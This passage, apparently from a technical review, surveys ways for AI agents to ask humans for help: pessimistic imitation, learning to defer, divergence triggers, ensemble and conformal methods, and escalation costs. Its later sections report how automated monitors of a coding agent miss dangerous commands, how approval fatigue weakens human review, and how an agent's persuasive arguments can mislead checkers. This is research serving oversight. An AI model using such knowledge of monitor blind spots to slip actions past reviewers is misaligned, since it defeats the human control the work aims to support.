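average of Σ θ³ ≤ k(24/w + 12)/α³

where the sum runs over all time. This doesn't mean that the questions ever stop. If the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never run out of new ones. By the millionth step it would ask once in a thousand decisions.

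The bound is useless for forecasting workload because its right-hand side is about 7 × 10¹⁹ with three actions and the values of w and α above. The researchers do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

Their toy example suggests that the imitator may ask for help far less often than the bound allows. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and randomly varies the choices to suit each client. The imitator started with about half a million models of this agent. A client would quit once the recommendations became 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator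 asked for help on about 4% of the steps where it had a decision to make.

The imitator was also cautious in the meantime. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave a certain combination of features a 22% chance for one client. Other models on the list gave it between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest estimate, choosing the combination 11% of the time.

The example worked because the half-million models included the true agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this requirement and the choice of α the main weakness of their results. The list of models could in theory contain every computer program that might describe the human, but nobody can compute the resulting probabilities exactly. Limiting the programs' running time makes the calculation possible in principle, though still far beyond any real computer.

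### An optimizer held to the pessimistic imitator

When Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent can stay close to an ordinary β and far from the people it imitates, they proposed this imitator as a replacement. Call its probabilities ν. As long as the true model stays on the list, ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action, and therefore

log[π(a)/τ(a)] ≤ log[π(a)/ν(a)]

Averaging over the agent's actions gives KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖ν), so an agent π that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator ν is also within 10 nats of the actual staff τ. An ordinary β could not guarantee this. If the staff never give out home addresses and the true model is on the list, ν is zero for that action, and the agent cannot take it under any finite KL budget.

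Adding a program to the pessimistic imitator's list can lower an action's probability but never raise it, so the reward-seeking programs that made harmful actions more probable under β cannot do so here.

The agent must be able to ask for help instead of acting. On the ticket in the table, the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so an agent that always acts diverges by at least −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats. A budget of 10 nats would last for at most 28 such tickets. An agent that asks for help on 30% of them and otherwise follows the imitator uses none of its budget. If the plausible models had no action in common, ν would be zero for every action and the agent could only ask.

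Cohen and colleagues sum up the usual penalty as "don't do anything I wouldn't do" and their own as "don't do anything I mightn't do". They did not test theirs in experiments, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator well.

### Why a learner needs enough help

The pessimistic imitator needs a list of models that includes the right one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces that list with an assumption about similar situations. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and each action has some probability of avoiding one. The agent never observes these probabilities, and their product across all steps is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus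 its own.

They assume that a mentor's answer carries over to similar cases. Suppose the mentor took an action in one situation, and the agent takes the same action in another situation at distance d from the first. The agent's action is then at most L × d less safe than what the mentor would do there, where L is a constant.

Even so, they prove that any algorithm that asks about a vanishing share of situations can have regret close to 1. The mentor could be perfectly safe while the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

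The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. The agent has two actions to choose from, and a coin flip decides which one is right in each section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose a run has a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. The similarity assumption limits the risk of catastrophe from each wrong action, which averages 1 in 40,000 when L = 1. But after 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

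The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. The agent could ask about every section if there were too few. If each step had its own section, each mistake would do so little harm under the similarity assumption that the agent would probably survive.

The result describes the worst case. Few real mentors follow rules that change at random from one small group of cases to the next, and the researchers' positive result excludes such mentors.

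### Acting alone only in familiar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that both the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero as runs get longer, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is enough:

- **The class has a finite Littlestone dimension.** This is the largest number of mistakes that the best possible learner could be forced to make, if it learned the right answer after each one. Situations may then arrive in any order, even one designed to mislead the agent.
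- **The class has a finite VC dimension, and situations are not too concentrated.** The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers.

Suppose, for example, that a mentor approves refunds below some unknown cutoff. Any single refund could be approved or refused, depending on the cutoff. With two refunds, no cutoff would have the mentor approve the larger and refuse the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1. The Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary could keep choosing amounts ever closer to the cutoff. The agent could still learn this rule if refund amounts are spread out, as they would be at most support desks.

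The agent uses a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which gives more weight to policies that matched the mentor's earlier answers. It asks the mentor a few questions at random to keep learning. It also asks when the situation is unfamiliar for the action it plans to take. If it plans to approve a refund, for example, it finds the most similar recorded case in which the mentor approved one, and asks if that case is too different from the current one.

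Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity rule limits how bad each mistake can be. If L is 0.5 and the nearest approved refund is 0.01 away, approving this one is at most 0.005 less safe than following the mentor. For longer runs, the agent uses a stricter familiarity rule, so the total risk falls even though it makes more decisions.

The similarity assumption is necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor could be fatal, and the researchers prove that the agent could not avoid every such mistake even under the VC condition.

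### Irreversible actions without resets

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low forever. An agent without help cannot know which is which, and it must not try them to find out. Some earlier definitions of regret compared the agent with a good policy only from the agent's current position. An agent in Hell would then count as successful, since no action there is better than any other. The paper instead compares separate runs of the agent and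 the mentor from the same start. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent does not, the agent's regret is nearly as large as the number of steps.

The proof has three stages:

1. It converts an algorithm that sees the right answer at every step into one that sees it only when it asks.
2. It adds the familiarity rule, which turns that algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. It shows that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

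The last stage needs no change to the algorithm. If the algorithm's total shortfall in safety is at most R, its shortfall in reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)R. For example, if R is 0.001 and T is one million, the agent loses at most about 1,000 units of reward out of a possible million.

Plaut and colleagues describe this as possibly the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One can see why from the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, the bound is about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. Lowering it to 1% with ten features would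 take 10⁴⁴ steps, and a support ticket would need many more than ten features to describe. Starting with recorded decisions could help considerably, since the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a description based on size alone would make two very different cases look alike. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

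Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent also learns from mentors without resets, but it goes back to weighing all possible models. Existing methods for learning to defer compare the system's success rate with a human expert's, which requires experience with similar cases. This agent defers to a mentor when it lacks that experience. The mentor has to know one safe action but does not need to recognize every dangerous one.

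The agent hands control to a mentor when its predicted value is low, and also at random times to learn strategies it might have missed. These random periods become rarer but longer. In the main theorem, the chance of starting one at step t is t^(−1/3), and each lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the agent's discount factor. If γ is 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but this could take longer than an operator's lifetime.

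### Predicting disagreement with a reference driver

Robotics researchers have tested simpler methods that give up most of these guarantees. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, started from DAgger, in which a learner drives and an expert records the right action for every situation the learner reaches. This quickly exhausts a human expert. Their version, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict, without asking the expert, when the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's. When it predicts this, the expert takes over.

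The threshold was a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, which classed about 22% of the initial training examples as unsafe. In a racing simulator, a learner trained only on recorded driving drove perfectly on three new tracks when the safety network could hand over control, which happened 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the learner drove perfectly without the safety network. A network that predicted departures one second ahead gave similar results, and a human driver would need at least that much warning.

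The expert in these tests was a program that read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, so the results do not show how well the network would predict a person's driving. The measure of departure covered only steering, so a learner that matched the expert's steering but hit a stopped car would count as safe. The safety network also relied on the learner's own network for its representation of the road, so it might miss anything the learner's network had not been trained to detect.

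Like a divergence trigger, SafeDAgger predicts the gap between the agent's action and the human's, but it does not measure how reliable that prediction is. The predictor is a trained network, so it is least reliable in new situations.

### Disagreement among copies

EnsembleDAgger adds a measure of uncertainty, which is how much the novice's several networks disagree. The novice acts only if its networks agree and its action is close to the expert's. Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks and setting both rules to let the novice act in the same share of situations. The agreement rule confined the novice to situations similar to the training data. The closeness rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its action matched the expert's by chance.

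In a harder test, Menda and colleagues trained five networks to control a simulated running robot, repeating each setting 100 times. For the same loss of performance while the novice and expert shared control, the agreement rule produced a better novice than the distance rule. But agreement alone does not limit how far the novice can depart from the expert in a familiar situation. Requiring both conditions always improved the performance of the novice and expert together, although it improved the novice itself only slightly and in only one setting.

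The method assumes that experts avoid danger, so that unfamiliar situations are riskier. Menda and colleagues note that this assumption fails where an expert must regularly pass close to danger to reach a goal. The method also assumes that the expert has one preferred action. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, networks trained to predict a single steering angle may all predict one that leads straight into it.

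### Asking when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one of them metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo drops the improbable ones. If more than one option remains, KnowNo asks a person for help.

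A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the cutoff. The developers collect scenarios in which they know the right step and score each one as 1 minus the model's probability for that step. Suppose they have 400 scenarios and want the right step to remain on the list 85% of the time. In the simplest version, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 341st as the cutoff. If that score is 0.92, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 8%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 65% and the metal one 25%, both stay on the list, so the robot asks for help.

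The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because poor probabilities lead to a lower cutoff and more questions. For tasks with several steps, the developers score each task by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios, and that people answer correctly. It also holds only on average, so if tickets about a new product make up 5% of the support desk's work, KnowNo could get every one of them wrong and still meet a target of 85%.

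An operator could calibrate KnowNo on what the staff did, and it would then list the actions staff might plausibly take. But it would treat variation in staff behavior as uncertainty. If staff used two greetings equally often, both would stay on the list and the agent would ask for help every time, whereas the pessimistic imitator would pick one. Ren and colleagues offer an extension for cases with several acceptable steps, but somebody has to label which steps are acceptable.

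### When every copy is wrong

The most obvious substitute for the pessimistic imitator's list is a set of networks, each trained on the staff's tickets to imitate them. For each action, an operator could use the lowest probability that any network gives. The guarantee then depends on at least one network giving the action a probability no higher than the actual probability that the staff would take it.

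Networks with the same design and the same training data can easily share an error. Suppose the staff never give out home addresses, but all five copies estimate the chance that they would at about 1 in 1,000. Because the copies agree, the agent has no reason to ask for help, and even the lowest of the five probabilities is too high. The copies would also agree if the training tickets accidentally included the agent's own decisions.

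New situations, such as the first day of a product launch, are harder. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of predicting the staff's cautious response. If the copies were independent, five would all miss it 59% of the time, and fifty would all miss it 0.5% of the time. But copies trained in the same way are not independent, and if they all favor the same simple rule, adding more of them doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such a set of models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the human's behavior.

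### Doubt and confident departures

An agent's uncertainty about what a human would do is a different signal from its divergence from what a human would do, and either can be large when the other is absent. In the table below, two models of the staff have equal weight, and β is their average.

| Agent's action | Probability in the two models | β | π | Log ratio to β | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
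| Closes a forgotten-password ticket unsolved | 1% and 1% | 1% | 35% | 3.56 | 0% |
| Refunds a product launched that day | 90% and 10% | 50% | 60% | 0.18 | 80% |

The models agree about forgotten passwords, so an agent that asked only when it was unsure what the staff would do would close the ticket without asking. A divergence trigger would stop it. With the new product, the agent is close to β, so the trigger would let it approve the refund. But β is only the average of two incompatible guesses about what the staff would do, and the pessimistic imitator would usually ask.

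Measuring the agent against the lowest plausible probability ν puts both signals into one number:

log(π/ν) = log(π/β) + log(β/ν)

The first term on the right is the gap and the second is the doubt. For the refund, they are 0.18 and 1.61 nats, a total of 1.79. That is below a threshold of 3 nats even though the two models' predictions differ on almost everything, so an operator should set a separate limit on the chance of asking for help.

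A person's answer also affects the two kinds of alarm differently. If the staff approve the refund, the model that predicted approval becomes nine times as probable as the other. With α at 0.001, the wrong model drops off the list after four approvals and the agent stops asking. When a reviewer solves the forgotten-password ticket, β barely changes, because it already predicted that. Every later closure of this kind therefore sets off the same alarm until the developers change the agent.

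## When is a departure worth a person's time?

The theory of when to hand over a decision starts from how much harm a mistake would do and whether a reviewer would catch it. Neither an agent's divergence from the imitation policy nor its doubt about the staff measures these quantities.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Chow's rule (1970) applies to a classifier that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 1 − c of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which sets the cutoff at 80%. The classifier should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so the estimate doesn't have to distinguish between them. A rough signal can therefore be good enough if it puts most cases on the correct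 side of the cutoff.

Chow's rule doesn't account for who handles the declined cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that detects melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The model is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment, so Chow's rule would pass them to the doctor. But if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer and proved that it reduces to the older method when the person's loss is the same in every case.

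Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors cost the same and asking is free. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If errors differ in cost and reviews take time, an agent should escalate when

expected loss if the agent acts > expected loss after review + cost of review

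The loss after review includes the reviewer's own mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* assumes that the reviewer is always right and sets the cutoff at 1 − 1/R, where an error is R times as bad as the burden of a review. If the reviewer is right with probability h, the cutoff falls to h − 1/R. For R = 4 and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the cutoff is 65% instead of 75%.

Mozannar and Sontag also showed how to train a network to follow their rule. They add one output, "defer", to the usual outputs for each answer, and minimize

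−log P(correct answer) − e × log P(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough network, "defer" gets the highest output when the expert is likelier to be right. For example, if the best answer is right 70% of the time and the expert 90%, the outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the network defers. Training both parts together also lets a small model concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. An operator who adds a trigger to a finished agent gives up this advantage.

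### Where divergence comes in

The escalation rule contains neither π nor β. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version of Chow's rule that includes a KL divergence, but that divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. An agent can be far from β and close to the truth, or the reverse.

The log ratio can therefore help only as evidence about who is likely to be wrong. At the support desk, closing a ticket unsolved and using the obscure repair both scored 3.56 nats. Suppose that letting a bad closure through costs 10, rejecting a good repair costs 4, and a review costs 1. Reviewers stop 80% of the bad closures but also reject half of the good repairs. If a share f of the flags are bad closures, the average gain from reviewing a flag is

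8f − 2(1 − f) − 1

This is positive only when f is above 30%. If reviewers rejected only a tenth of the good repairs, review would be worthwhile whenever f was above about 17%. The operator has to learn f from the results of earlier flags, because it can't be calculated from the log ratio.

Old records are a poor source for this number. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extends learning-to-defer methods to actions that earn a reward, such as price offers, where the records show only the result of the action someone took. If people always acted the same way in some kind of case, the records contain no evidence about the alternatives, which are the actions a divergence trigger flags. The paper also notes that in many settings, people who always make the same choice do so because they know the job. Divergence should predict errors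 best in those settings, and worst where people are consistent out of habit.

### Asking now or waiting

A rule that considers each step alone can trigger human review too late. Suppose a caller who has lost access to an account asks the support agent to change its email address, and there is a 5% chance the caller is a thief. The change does no damage by itself, but a thief could then empty the $400 balance. A $2 review before the change prevents an expected loss of up to $20, while a review at the next step may not prevent any of it.

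Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare two futures at every step. In one, a person decides now. In the other, the model decides now and can defer at the next step. Both include any later deferrals. The method defers when

P(value of waiting < value of deferring now − c) > τ

where c is the cost of deferring and τ is a limit on the probability that waiting turns out worse. The researchers suggest a smaller c in critical care than for chronic illness. Since nobody knows exactly how patients will respond, the method draws many plausible models of their responses from past records. It works backward from the last step in each model and counts the share of models in which waiting is worse.

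In tests where conditions changed over time, this approach gave a better balance between long-term outcomes and the number of deferrals. Waiting can also be better than asking immediately. If the caller's next message will probably establish their identity, and the agent does nothing irreversible in the meantime, asking now wastes a review. A divergence trigger would be little use here, because changing email addresses is routine work for staff.

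### Intervening on value instead of difference

Some methods for training robots and simulated cars hand over control when the expected result is bad, whether or not the action is unusual. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, studied a student program that learns to drive while a teacher program can take control. Under a rule based on action differences, the teacher takes over whenever the student assigns too little probability to the teacher's action. If the teacher would cautiously follow a slow car, the student never gets to overtake it.

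Their alternative is to intervene only when

value if the teacher drives from now on − value if the student takes one step and the teacher drives after that > ε

Overtaking can then go ahead if its expected result is good. Staff at a support desk can similarly ask whether they would be much worse off taking over the ticket after the agent's step than before it.

Xue and colleagues prove that their value rule keeps the pair's total reward no more than ε/(1 − γ) below the teacher's, where γ is the discount factor. The corresponding bound for the action rule grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The action rule also limits how far the pair can surpass the teacher. In a driving simulator, students trained with the value rule did about equally well with good, mediocre and poor teachers, while an existing method based on action differences did much worse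 with the weaker two. However, the action-based method did better than the value rule on one of three simulated robot tasks.

*ThriftyDAgger* estimates risk as 1 minus the discounted probability that the robot will complete its task. It sets its thresholds according to how often the operator is willing to be asked for help. If the operator wants requests on about 1% of steps, it sets the risk threshold at the level that only 1% of earlier steps exceeded, and it sets the novelty threshold the same way. The researchers compared it with SafeDAgger, which hands over control based on the predicted difference between the robot's action and the human's, in a simulated task of threading a ring onto a peg. They also had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game.

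| Measure | SafeDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, after training | 24 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Success with help available | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Handovers per successful training run | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Human actions per successful training run | 20 | 44 |
| Three robots: tasks completed | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Three robots: handovers | 22.1 | 7.9 |
| Three robots: pairs found in the memory game | 17.7 | 33.0 |

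ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often but kept them longer each time. Removing either the risk measure or the novelty measure reduced success without help to 49 of 100.

These methods need a trustworthy measure of success. That is easy to get when the task is putting a ring on a peg, because anyone can see whether the ring is on. But if a support desk counts silent customers as satisfied, a value estimate trained on that score would rate closing the ticket highly, and the value rule would let the agent close it without review. A divergence trigger does not use the score, so it is most useful where nobody trusts the available estimates of value.

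### Rare harm and false alarms

When harm is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a trigger flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 actions it produces on average

- 1 × 90% = 0.9 correct flags
- 9,999 × 5% = 500 false alarms

About one flag in 557 marks a harmful action. At $2 per review, finding one harmful action costs about $1,100, so reviewing the flags pays only if a harmful action does more damage than that. Catching every harmful action would barely help, since one flag in 501 would then mark one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share to one in 57.

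Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a working automatic check on the commands of the company's coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous ones. A slower second stage examined only the actions the first had flagged. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of the real actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 911 would be correct after the first stage and one in 49 after both. A divergence trigger could serve as the first stage, with a slower check screening its flags before they reach reviewers.

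The flags also differ in what is at stake. In this invented example, a review costs $2 and always corrects a mistake.

| Agent's action | Log ratio | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an odd greeting | 5.0 | 50% | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Closes a ticket unsolved | 3.6 | 90% | $10 | $9 |
| Deletes an account, recoverable for 30 days | 1.5 | 2% | $20 | $0.40 |
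| Deletes an account permanently | 1.5 | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |

A trigger set at 3 nats sends the greeting and the closed ticket to review, but the expected losses justify reviewing the closed ticket and the permanent deletion. The two deletions have the same log ratio and the same chance of being wrong, but only the permanent one is worth a person's time, because the other can be undone. Chow's rule can account for this if the penalty for declining varies by case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For the recoverable deletion, the loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from an error, so the agent should act if it is at least 90% likely to be right. For the permanent one, the cutoff is 99.96%.

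Anthropic's system sorts actions by possible damage before it checks them. It skips the check for searches and other steps that cannot change anything, and for edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can inspect and reverse. If a similar filter at the support desk removed 90% of all actions and none of the harmful ones, one in 1,000 of the remaining actions would be harmful, and about one in 57 of the original trigger's flags would point to a harmful action. The filter would help as much as cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, without requiring a better detector.

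### Tests of when to ask

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), which compares rules for passing control between a novice agent and an expert. The novice has mastered one set of tasks and then faces altered ones, such as larger mazes or harder video-game levels. Each step the expert takes carries a penalty, and the score covers a range of penalty sizes. The researchers had to choose each rule without access to the expert or the altered tasks, so they simulated the setup with a deliberately weakened novice and used the original novice as the expert.

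None of the 23 methods compared in 19 environments was best in more than three. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules based on the novice agent's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed a novelty detector in 10 of the 19.

Asking for help at random probably did well because a novice on altered tasks is often wrong, so an expert's help is useful at many moments. It would do badly where harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, reviewing 500 at random would find it 5% of the time, while the trigger in the earlier calculation would flag it 90% of the time. Random review of the same number of decisions is still an easy baseline to run, and any trigger ought to beat it.

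YRC-Bench did not test divergence from an imitation policy, and its experts were programs. But rules trained on the altered tasks with the actual expert did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, which suggests that training a trigger on the real work with the real reviewers would help a lot.

A language model could also apply the escalation rule itself, given the costs and its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They gave each model the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases, asked for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on it or escalate. They used the answers to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

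This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even when certain to be right. A threshold of 56% suits a job where an error costs 2.3 times as much as a review, and 91% suits one where an error costs 11 times as much. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so an operator who switches models may unintentionally change the number of escalations.

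The models' estimates of their own accuracy caused separate problems. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors canceled out. Its estimates were 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of comments. If the right cutoff is 75%, a model that is overconfident by 10 points will act whenever its real chance of being right is at least 65%.

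The researchers then tried to correct the models' behavior for a job where an error costs four times as much as an escalation.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation raised its score to nearly 100% across a range of cost ratios, even on the film decisions, which were not in its training data. The model learned to use an accuracy figure it was given, but it did not learn how accurate its own answers were. When the researchers left out the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score then fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted four times as much as an escalation.

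An operator could use past reviews and the log ratio to help calculate that figure. Suppose reviewers found that 30% of refunds with a log ratio above 3 were wrong, compared with 2% of other refunds. At a cost ratio of 4, the agent should escalate the unusual refunds, which are right only 70% of the time, and go ahead with the others. If the two error rates were the same, the operator could stop using divergence for refunds.

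### How well people review

All these calculations depend on how reviewers respond to a flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

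Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own code. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even so, if a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the cost of stopping one in the earlier example rises from about $1,100 to about $8,200.

Reviewer fatigue also means that flagging more actions can stop fewer harmful ones. If a trigger flags 90% of harmful actions but leaves reviewers so tired that they catch only 5% of those, it stops 4.5% of all harmful actions. If a stricter trigger flags only 50% but leaves reviewers alert enough to catch 17% of those, it stops 8.5%.

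People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject many of these over taste, but they evidently read them. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, another Anthropic study found that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. An operator might do better to ask for one decision about how to handle a ticket than for ten about its steps.

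Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can affect even people who check that output. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defects. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a detailed log of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster.

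These studies concern bad actions that reviewers let through. They do not measure how often reviewers reject a good action because it is unfamiliar, as the professional commentators might have done with AlphaGo's move 37. That rate accounted for the difference between 17% and 30% in the break-even calculation, and it is likely to be high for the actions that a divergence trigger selects.

### What a reviewer can add

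A reviewer who asks only "Would I have done this?" repeats the work of the imitation policy. At a threshold of 3 nats, β gives every flagged action a probability below 5%. If β is accurate and reviewers approve only what they would have done themselves, they will reject at least 95% of flagged actions, whether those actions are good or bad. The operator could get nearly the same result without reviewers by blocking every flagged action.

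Review adds information only if reviewers approve good actions more often than bad ones. Suppose half the flagged actions are good. If reviewers approve 90% of the good actions and 20% of the bad ones, an approved action has an 82% chance of being good. If they approve 5% of both, an approved action still has only a 50% chance of being good.

Reviewers can do better than β when they have information it lacks. The theory of learning to defer allows for this. The doctor in the melanoma example can run further tests, and Mozannar and Sontag consider experts with information that privacy rules keep from the model. At the support desk, a reviewer could phone the customer or try the obscure repair on a spare device. The reviewer would then be judging whether the action will solve the customer's problem, regardless of whether staff would have thought of it.

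An agent's explanation may help a reviewer less than expected, because the agent can argue persuasively for a bad action. Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's comments or the output of its tools. Adding these made it worse at spotting commands that went beyond what the user had authorized. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. People may respond differently from a model, but these results suggest showing a reviewer the customer's exact words beside the effects of the proposed action, and withholding the agent's argument until the reviewer has formed a view.

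Evidence about outcomes is even more useful, though it takes time to collect. If a new repair is easy to undo, reviewers could allow it on 20 tickets and call those customers a week later. If it worked every time, the operator could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 14% of similar cases. The operator could then decide whether to keep sending the repair for review, based on how bad a failure would be.

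## What is missed when both policies share a blind spot?

When the agent and the imitation policy make the same mistake, there is no divergence to trigger a review, so reviewers cannot correct it. The resulting harm depends on how often this happens. Experiments on ordinary software and on language models suggest that shared mistakes occur far more often than they would by chance.

### How two policies come to agree on a mistake

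An imitation policy also learns people's common errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best language model tested answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models learn falsehoods by imitating text from the web.

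Those models date from the time of GPT-3, and both they and the benchmark are now out of date. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or outdated. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier could often separate the right answers from the wrong ones using six surface features. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model has unlearned the misconceptions. Models still accept many of the same falsehoods. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models and found that, after adjusting for a tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 21% of TruthfulQA's false claims on average.

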